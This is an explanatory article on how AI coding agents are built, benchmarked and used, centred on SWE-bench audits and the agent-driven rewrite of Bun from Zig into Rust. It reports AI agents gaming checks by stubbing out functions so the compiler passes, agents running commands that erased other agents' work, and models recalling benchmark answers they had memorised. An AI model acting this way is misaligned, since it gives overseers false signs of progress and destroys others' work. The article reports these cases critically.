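# Which Software Tasks AI Coding Tools Handle Well, and Where They Fail in Production

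## How coding agents work and how their code is judged

A coding agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Older coding tools completed the line a programmer was typing or produced a block of code for the programmer to paste in and test, whereas an agent also tests the code itself. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. Programmers use agents for jobs ranging from one-character corrections to translating a whole program into another programming language, as in Jarred Sumner's 2026 rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript.

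A coding agent's model runs inside a scaffold, ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The research group Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on the test of that name. The model receives a description of the problem, a copy of the project's code, and tools for running commands and for viewing and changing files. On each turn it takes one action, and the scaffold sends back the output. The model's only memory between turns is this growing conversation, which the scaffold passes in again every time, so the total text to process rises with the square of the number of turns. Epoch AI therefore caps this total, though it has seen models reach the cap only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

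The quality of the scaffold affects an agent's score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a case in which a custom scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2% with no change to the model.

### One bug fix, from issue to merge

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. One of its users filed an issue, a public bug report, which pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. The rule for valid usernames is a regular expression, a compact pattern that the text must match. In Python the symbol `$` at the end of a pattern matches the end of the text, but it also matches just before a final newline. The symbol `\Z` matches only the very end. The human programmer who fixed the bug made this change in two places:

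```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

An agent working on the same issue would start by searching the code for the validator named in the issue. If it opens the wrong file, it won't find the validator there and will search again. Next it would probably reproduce the bug with a short script that passes the name "alice" followed by a newline to the validator. Django should raise an error. When it doesn't, the agent has confirmed the bug and has a script it can rerun after every edit.

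The agent then edits the code. Suppose it writes `\z` in lower case, which is correct in several other languages. The Python versions of that period raise a "bad escape" error when they process the pattern, and the message is enough for the agent to capitalize the letter. But Django has two validators, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, each with its own copy of the pattern. If the agent corrects only one copy and its script runs only that validator, no error appears. The agent will catch the mistake if it rereads the file or writes a test for both validators. Otherwise it will report success with one copy still wrong.

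Next, the agent runs Django's existing tests to check whether the edit has caused a regression, meaning it has broken something that used to work. It then opens a pull request, a code change submitted for review before it enters the project. The pull request triggers continuous integration, a service that runs the project's checks on every proposed change, usually on clean machines and often under several versions of the language. If a check fails, the agent can read the resulting log and try again.

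The last check is review by a maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts and is responsible for its upkeep. A maintainer might ask what happens to people whose existing usernames end in a newline and who will now get an error when they edit their profiles. Nobody could tell from the issue's title that this problem exists, and the tests would cover it only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the change.

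### The terms for what was checked

The issue served as the specification, a statement of what the software must do. Specifications can be prose, examples, tests or an existing program to match. This one was short and nearly complete, which is unusual. Most of the automatic tests in Django's test suite check Django's own internals and would be useless to any other framework. The tests in a conformance suite don't depend on any one implementation, so they can be used to check new ones. JavaScript has such a suite, Test262, which any browser maker can run against its own engine.

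The verification harness is everything that automatically shows an agent whether its work is right. It includes tests, logs from the running system, and error messages from compilers, which translate code into a form the machine can run. It also includes type checkers, which catch errors such as a piece of text where the code needs a number, and fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of random input until something breaks.

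A harness helps much less with maintainability, which is how easily people can later understand, change and extend code without breaking it. The Django patch, for example, repeats the same pattern in two classes, so whoever next changes the rule has to remember both. Programmers call this technical debt, meaning future work created by shortcuts in the present code. Two duplicate lines add almost no work, but thousands of them, spread over a program that nobody has read closely, can add a great deal, even if every test passes.

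### How SWE-bench turns issues into tasks

The Django bug is a task in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that was the standard measure of coding ability in new models for about two years. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue in one of twelve open-source Python projects and also changed the project's tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the human fix, called the gold patch, or the tests used to grade its work.

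Grading uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username bug, such a test must submit a name with a trailing newline and expect a rejection. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass after it, which guards against regressions. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the share of solved tasks is the resolve rate. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes project history from after the issue, since an agent could otherwise look up the answer.

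Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests were too specific. OpenAI paid for a review in which three software developers checked each of 1,699 tasks. It published the 500 tasks they kept as SWE-bench Verified, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

The 500 tasks are mostly small. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under fifteen minutes for 39% of them, between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django alone. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a company's private code or work that starts with deciding what to build.

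### What the audits found

Models have more or less reached the limit of what SWE-bench Verified can measure. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the figure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

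The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one of them and the tests cover all three.

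Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid, after inspecting 40 that the five leading systems had all failed. OpenAI counted about 82 invalid tasks, or 16% of the full set, and no one has yet checked the tasks that o3 solved reliably. OpenAI's figure is the better one to use because it examined more tasks with more reviewers and published examples that anyone can check, although it has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures. If 16% of the tasks are flawed, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading models were three points below that in February.

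The scores were also inflated because models had seen the answers. OpenAI had one model question three others about the tasks, and each of the three could reproduce details of some of the fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash described the issue in the username task and gave the exact change from `$` to `\Z` when given only the task's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

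OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also moved its public scoreboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

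Some of those flaws inflate the models' scores. Engineers judged that in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Brand and Denain had raised a related worry about the older benchmark, which runs only the test files that the original programmer touched and can miss damage elsewhere. Tests that reject correct code can therefore lower a resolve rate while tests that accept bad code raise it, and the single percentage does not separate the two effects. OpenAI traces both problems to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and never meant them as a neutral standard for every possible solution.

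### Measuring by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different yardstick, which does not run out at 100%. It measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any human length *t*. In a simple form the curve is

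p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. It is always shorter, and on a shallow curve it is very much shorter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, since the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set of tasks had too few long ones to separate the best models. METR has since added longer tasks, and the current figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant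 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowance for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent bias in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the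 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project well would be quicker. The tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR says that performance drops substantially when it grades the work as a whole instead. The November update included a few tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none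 of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Three conditions and three views

The username bug was an easy case because its specification was nearly complete, a test could show whether the fix worked, and little depended on the patch's design. Most disputes about coding agents concern work that lacks at least one of these advantages. The questions in these disputes are how complete the specification is, whether a machine can check the result, and how much long-term upkeep and security matter.

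Some people argue that success depends on clear specifications and automatic checks, and that an agent with both can write production code even for very large jobs. Others argue that when a failure would do little harm and the code will be short-lived, people can accept an agent's work with little or no reading, a practice known as vibe coding. The opposing view is that code can pass its tests and still not be good enough for production, because maintainers reject patches that pass every test, and because poor design and weak security cause problems later, when somebody has to change the code or an attacker finds the hole.

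## The view that clear specifications and automatic checks decide success

The strongest evidence for the view that clear specifications and automatic checks decide success comes from 2026, when agents translated several very large programs into new programming languages and existing tests showed where the translations were wrong.

### Practice in training and retries in use

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the jobs most exposed to automation in the 1980s were those, such as typing and bookkeeping, whose rules a programmer could write down exactly. Modern AI doesn't need written rules because its developers set an objective and let training search for a neural network that scores well on it. The most exposed jobs are therefore now the ones whose results people can verify.

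Karpathy defines a verifiable task as one that a model can practise. The model must be able to start again from a clean state and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must score each one. Bug fixing fits well because a computer can restore the old files in a moment, run an attempt in minutes and use the test results as the score. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For work that no program can score, models have to gain skill as a by-product of other training or by imitating human examples. Karpathy uses this difference to explain why models can outdo experts at mathematics and code but lag at work that needs strategy, context or common sense. Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, makes a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification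 and verifier's law* and anticipates a world in which AI solves anything that people can measure.

The same checks also help when people use the finished model, because an agent that can run the tests can detect a failure and try again. Simon Willison, one of the creators of Django, follows this closely on his blog about AI tools. In November 2025, Willison (2025) highlighted Karpathy's passage on practice, and Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, collects projects in which agents work against a conformance suite. One unusual example is whenwords, Drew Breunig's library for turning times into phrases like "3 hours ago". It contains a specification and a file of tests but no code. The user gives both to an agent, which writes the library in the user's chosen language.

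Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, reached the same conclusion after the Bun rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes him as finding Anthropic's Claude Fable model "most excellent at hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". In reinforcement learning, a reward function is the rule that scores attempts, but Hashimoto uses the term more loosely for any job where the agent can tell how well it is doing.

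### What a checker is worth

A small model shows how much the quality of the checker matters. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *p*, and that the checker passes every right attempt along with a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Then a share *p* of all attempts are right and pass, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass anyway. Of the work that passes, the share that is right is

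p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If an agent is right half the time and its checker lets through 5% of wrong attempts, 95% of the work that passes is right, and the agent needs about two attempts per task on average. If the checker lets through half of the wrong attempts, only 67% of the work that passes is right. A weaker agent that is right one time in ten reaches 69% with the strict checker, slightly ahead of the stronger agent with the lax one, though it needs about seven attempts per task. In this model, halving *f*, the share of wrong attempts the checker lets through, improves the accuracy of passing work exactly as much as doubling the agent's odds of being right.

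Even 95% accuracy per file is not enough for a large program. One with 1,448 source files, the size of Bun, would still contain about 70 wrong files. Adding checks reduces errors quickly if their misses are unrelated. Two such checkers that each let through 5% of wrong attempts would together let through 0.25%, leaving about four wrong files.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false, because an agent that has misread a task will probably misread it again. Suppose the agent gets half of its tasks right on the first attempt and can never get the others right. Each retry on a task it can't do is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the checker. With *f* at 5%, a wrong answer passes within 20 attempts on 64% of those tasks, and the share of passed work that is right drops from 95% after one attempt to 61%. With unlimited retries it drops to 50%, the same as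 with no checker.

Real agents also read the error messages, so later attempts can be better than earlier ones. The same feedback can also lead an agent to pass the checks without doing the job, which programmers call test gaming. Both happened in the Bun rewrite.

### How agents rewrote Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it about 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand. JavaScript engines release memory automatically, and Bun's mixture of the two methods kept producing bugs. Some code never released memory, and some used memory after releasing it, which can crash the program. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it, and Rust automatically releases most memory when the program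 has finished with a value.

Large rewrites have had a bad reputation since at least 2000, when the programmer Joel Spolsky called them the worst strategic mistake a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code thoroughly about a year, during which they could have fixed nothing else. But Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had access to a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and set aside a week to see whether it could do the rewrite.

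Sumner chose to translate everything at once, since a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. The Rust was to follow the Zig almost line by line, so that the program would behave the same and the team would still recognize the code. Most importantly, Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. As Willison points out, the tests could therefore serve as a conformance suite for the new version.

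The work began with a three-hour conversation in which Sumner and Claude settled how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote these decisions up in a porting guide of about 600 lines. Under one rule, agents could not use raw pointers, which bypass Rust's memory checks, merely to silence the compiler. Other agents then went through every field of every data structure, worked out how long its memory had to last and recorded the answer in a table.

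The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner calls the fault-finding step adversarial review. Each reviewer starts with a fresh conversation, and its only job is to find reasons the code is wrong. The reason for this separation is that a model tends to defend code it has just written, as a human author does.

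One bug the reviewers caught involved a pipe, a channel through which two programs exchange data. The Rust code called a library to close the pipe. The library closes it a moment later and needs the pipe's memory until then, but Rust would have released that memory as soon as the surrounding code finished. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to it and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer found the mistake from the changed lines alone, without seeing the author's reasoning.

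The full run went wrong within two minutes. All the agents were working in one folder, and some used commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents in each. At peak the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

The agents then used compiler errors as their task list. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, and untangling the dependencies between them exposed some 16,000 errors. For each part, the workflow ran the compiler once, saved the errors to a file and grouped them by source file. The agents worked through the groups with the same cycle of fixing and review. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, they did this between midnight and 11:30 a.m.

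During this stage, some agents that were told to get every part to compile replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty placeholders. The compiler was the only automatic check at that point, and an empty function compiles. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

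Once the program compiled, the agents got it to print its version number, then to run its main commands, and then to run tests. In the first continuous integration run, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were failing, and after another day and a half everything passed on Linux. Windows took longest, and on 14 May 2026, eleven days after the start, the full suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, tried some commands by hand and merged the code. Nobody had skipped or deleted a test, and the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux alone.

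The agents had translated 535,496 lines of Zig for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents a line. For each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, they reread about a hundred that the system had stored from earlier turns. Sumner spent much of the time watching the output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. He also compared many of the Rust files with the Zig originals, but the million-line change was too large for him to read in full.

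### Two regressions the tests missed

By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does something different. One was in the part of Bun that updates a web page while a developer edits it. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```
// Zig: the call runs in every build
assert(try graph.insertStale(file, false) == refresh_index);

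// Rust: release builds drop the whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file, false)? == refresh_index);
```

An assertion states something the programmer expects to be true and stops the program if it is false. This one also calls `insertStale`, which adds a file to the list of files that Bun tracks. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` would have looked like a faithful translation to a reviewer comparing the two lines, but it exists only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. The compiler removes it, along with the call inside it, from the release builds that users get. As a result, live updating broke for some projects that used the React framework, while debug builds went on working.

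The other regression was a leftover placeholder:

```
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

Bun keeps one shared list of long filenames, and when the list fills up it continues in extra blocks of memory. Each block held up to 2,048 names in the Zig version. In the Rust version, an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying the real value would be added in a later phase, and nobody replaced it. This cut the limit from about 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The smaller limit also exposed an old bug at the end of the list, which the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig release builds would have written past the end of the list without detecting the error, while the Rust version shut down.

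The tests couldn't catch this because none used that many filenames. As with the stubbed functions, the agent wrote something temporary and the checks accepted it. A quick search for comments like "stand-in" before the merge might have found it.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied the day after Sumner published his account, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the mistakes in a million lines of new code when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model and Kelley's relationship with Bun had already broken down.

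The objection is partly right, since the new code passed the tests and still had 19 regressions. But the tests were better suited to checking the port than to finding Bun's old bugs. Those were mostly memory errors that appeared only under unusual conditions, such as a user's function running at exactly the wrong moment, and ordinary tests rarely reproduce such conditions. In the port, the tests had to show whether the new program did what the old one did, and more than a million checks of ordinary behaviour are a good way to do that. The formula's *f* therefore differs for each kind of mistake, and for Bun's tests it was low for broken features and high for memory errors.

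The Rust compiler covers much of that gap because it checks the code for memory errors without having to trigger them. But programmers can mark code as `unsafe`, which turns off some of the compiler's guarantees, and about 4% of Bun's Rust lines were in such blocks in July. Most of those blocks are a single line that calls a C or C++ library. Sumner reports that version 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version. One of them leaked about 3 MB of memory every time a program used Bun to bundle its code. After 2,000 builds, the old version was using 6.7 GB, while the new one levelled off at about 0.6 GB.

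The compiler and the tests don't help much with code that looks right in both languages but behaves differently in each. The AI reviewers were meant to catch such code, and Kelley overlooks them in calling the code unreviewed. But the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they probably shared some of its blind spots. When checkers tend to miss the same things, adding more of them helps much less than multiplying their miss rates would imply.

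Kelley has a stronger case that the rewrite was not the best remedy. Sumner credits a speed gain of 2% to 5% largely to an optimization that works across languages, and Kelley replies that Zig had offered it for as long as Bun had existed. He thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by having engineers work on them, and that Bun had not done enough of this. Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun's interfaces around the clock before the rewrite, but Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that they did no fuzzing. Kelley doesn't dispute that the agents could do the rewrite. He had doubted that the technology was ready for it, and he writes, "But he did it".

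### From the merge to a release

Merging the code did not establish that it was safe for public use, so Sumner's team then ran eleven rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of all Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and few users noticed any other difference. Willison confirmed the switch by searching his copy of Claude Code, where he found Bun's new version number and the names of 563 Rust files.

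Other users had to wait for a stable release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on 27 July that Bun had published none for eleven weeks, its longest gap since 2022. Over 18 days the number of open pull requests from Bun's coding bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood also argues that $165,000 understates the cost because it leaves out the test machines and the months of work after the merge, and guesses that the total was nearing $800,000. The $165,000 does leave out those costs, but the $800,000 is only an illustration because it assumes a cost of $10,000 a day.

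By mid-August the number of pull requests had passed 5,000 and the team had missed several release dates. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen took this as a sign of trouble and asked why Bun had not put the same AI effort into improving the Zig code.

Bun (2026) released version 1.4, its first stable version written in Rust, on 20 August. The team had fixed more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older and more widely used program that Bun aims to replace. These tests partly answer Kelley, because programmers outside Bun wrote them for a different program, and Bun now has to pass them after every change. Bun passes 403 of the 415 tests for Node's main web-server module, but only 28 of the 81 for its test runner.

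The updates since then look like ordinary maintenance. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists 166 fixed issues in the October update, which also adds a TypeScript type checker that the team ported from Microsoft's. The port passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and runs about three to six times as fast as the original. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's blog post from November, describes four things that broke when the developer moved two small tools to version 1.4.4. One was a malformed configuration file that the old version accepted and the new one rejects. Small edits fixed all four problems, which look like the result of deliberate changes in Bun's behaviour, not translation errors.

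The stable release came 109 days after the port began, about ten times as long as the eleven days reported in headlines. The team also did much other work in that time, so the port alone might have been ready sooner. But the part that agents could check automatically took only the first tenth of the period.

### GitHub's gradual port and a small one for Ladybird

In 2026 GitHub used a different approach to port a program of similar size, the Copilot agent runtime, which runs GitHub's coding agent, including its sessions, tools and calls to AI models. GitHub wanted to build the runtime directly into programs written in six languages, which was hard to do with the existing TypeScript version. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the translation into Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this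 size before agents.

The result was more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in tokens. Engineer's Codex reports that Toub spent about three weeks of his own time on it and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version runs three to six times as fast as the old one, and faster still when built into another program.

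Toub's team ported one component at a time, keeping the old and new parts working together through N-API, an interface that lets a Node.js program call Rust code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The team published 135 releases along the way. Each release let users find mistakes in a small amount of new code, whereas most Bun users received the whole translation at once. This approach required the temporary joining code that Sumner had wanted to avoid. The two methods took about the same time from the first day to a finished release, 102 days for GitHub and 109 for Bun.

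GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections to other languages. Still, no human read all 800,000 lines. Both teams relied on checks and partial reading for code that programmers would once have expected a colleague to read in full.

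A much smaller port had a stricter check. In February 2026, Willison described how Andreas Kling, lead developer of the new web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling chose the stages that read JavaScript and turn it into simple instructions for the engine, which the Test262 conformance suite covers thoroughly. He decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of short prompts. The port took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand.

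Kling also required the Rust version to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the C++ version. This is a much stricter test than a conformance suite because it can expose differences that nobody thought to write a test for. The comparison found no differences, and Kling reported no regressions. But at Bun's rate of 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust, or 0.6 per 25,000 lines, a port of Ladybird's size could easily have had none.

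### Why ports are the best case

In a port, the old program is the specification. It defines what the new program should do for every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. A team can create another test by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results, so it can keep lowering *f* for as long as it is willing to add tests. Nobody has to decide which features to build or how they should look. Engineer's Codex points out that new software depends on such decisions, and that people often find the right answers only by trial and error.

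The old program can still behave in ways nobody expects. Bun's Zig code for reading one type of text took two bytes at a time and ignored any single byte left over at the end. The agents replaced it with a Rust function that shuts the program down when a byte is left over, which caused another of the 19 regressions. Probably no document told programmers to ignore the extra byte. Users relied on the behaviour without knowing it existed, and the agents had no test that would reveal it. Engineer's Codex describes hidden behaviour like this as the main thing that agents miss.

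FastRender, a browser that the coding company Cursor built with agents, gives some idea of what happens without an old program to copy. In January 2026 hundreds of agents worked on it for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, with the official web standards in the project folder. At first the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After the developers added instructions, Willison got it running and found that it displayed real pages legibly but with obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign beside Google's search button. He was still impressed. By late July, according to Lockwood, nobody had changed the code for months. The comparison with Bun isn't clean because FastRender used earlier models, but the two projects clearly differed in what the agents could check their code against.

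### Old systems without tests

The ports that succeeded had good tests from the beginning, which many old programs lack. In December 2025 a Microsoft engineer, Galen Hunt, advertised a job on a team that aimed to remove all C and C++ code from the company by 2030. Its guiding goal was for one engineer to convert a million lines in a month. Four days later Hunt said that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI.

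Arie van Deursen, a professor of software engineering at Delft University of Technology, worried about how the advertisement would sound to people in charge of old systems elsewhere. van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI will let a few engineers modernize millions of lines within months. The danger is that governments and banks will put off necessary work while they wait for such engineers to arrive. Van Deursen recommends that they start at once on five jobs:

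- separate the system into components that they can replace one at a time
- make sure that people understand what the system is supposed to do
- make the code more uniform
- build thorough tests, partly by recording what the old system does
- prepare to run old and new components side by side and compare the results

None of these jobs involves translation, and all of them cost money.

Agents have since reached the speed that Hunt wanted. Bun's port averaged about 1.5 million lines a month up to the merge, or about 150,000 a month up to the stable release. But Bun already met most of van Deursen's conditions. It had a huge test suite and an engineer who had written the first version himself. The Pragmatic Engineer lists both as requirements for repeating the port, along with a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work.

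Uniform code looks like the least necessary condition. Kelley describes Bun's Zig code as "Hacks on top of hacks", and the agents translated it anyway. If he is right about its quality, clean code matters less for a port than good tests do. Owners of messy old systems would still need those tests. Agents can write many of them by recording what the old system does, but when the old and new versions disagree, somebody has to know which is right. For the systems that handle taxes, payments and social security, which are van Deursen's main concern, people with that knowledge may be harder to find than engineers to do the translation.

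## The view that low-stakes code needs little review

Checks as thorough as those behind the Bun and Ladybird ports take a lot of work to build, and much software is too small or short-lived to justify them. Even an hour spent reading a script that somebody will run once and delete may be wasted. Supporters of this view would let an agent write such code and judge it only by whether it seems to work.

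### What vibe coding means

Karpathy named the practice in a post on X in February 2025. He described speaking his requests to an AI code editor, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in with no comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

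Willison (2025) reprinted the post about six weeks later in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, because people were applying the term "vibe coding" to any programming with AI. Willison reserves it for building software with a model without reviewing the code. He considers it ordinary software development if the programmer has read the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, even if a model wrote every line.

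The looser usage spread anyway. A year after Karpathy's post, Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, called vibe coding a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight. Programmers also lacked a name for the disciplined kind. Willison (2025) half-jokingly proposed the title of his post, *Vibe engineering*, but by late February 2026 he thought "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred term. Karpathy had used it that month in a post reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026). Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, prefers "agentic programming" for work in which a model writes all the code but programmers still review it and care about its structure.

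Karpathy worked differently on a more serious project later in 2025, writing about 8,000 lines of it almost entirely by hand because he found the agents of the time "net unhelpful", according to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It*. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* draws on a 2026 interview in which Karpathy describes the tools as only "kind of helpful" until the end of 2025.

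### When review costs more than it saves

The argument for skipping review is economic. Bugs in a prototype, a one-off script or a personal dashboard do little damage, and the code will soon be gone, so a review takes more time than it saves. The argument can be written as a rule. Skip the review if

p × C + U < R

Here *p* is the chance that the code contains a defect a review would have caught, and *C* is the cost of that defect. *U* is the expected extra upkeep if nobody reads the code, and *R* is the cost of the review. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

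| | One-day analysis script | Billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect that review would catch (*p*) | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of the defect (*C*) | $300 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of defects (*p* × *C*) | $30 | $15,000 |
| Extra upkeep (*U*) | $0 | $7,200 |
| Expected cost of skipping review | $30 | $22,200 |
| Cost of review (*R*) | $100 | $4,000 |

In both columns, a programmer's time costs $100 an hour. The script takes an hour to review, and a mistake in it wastes three hours. The billing service has 5,000 lines, takes a week to review and runs for three years, and its programmers spend two extra hours a month on upkeep if nobody has read the code. Skipping the review makes sense for the script but would be a bad mistake for the billing service. A much better agent might cut the billing service's *p* to 3%, but the expected cost of skipping the review would still be $8,700, mostly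 because of the extra upkeep.

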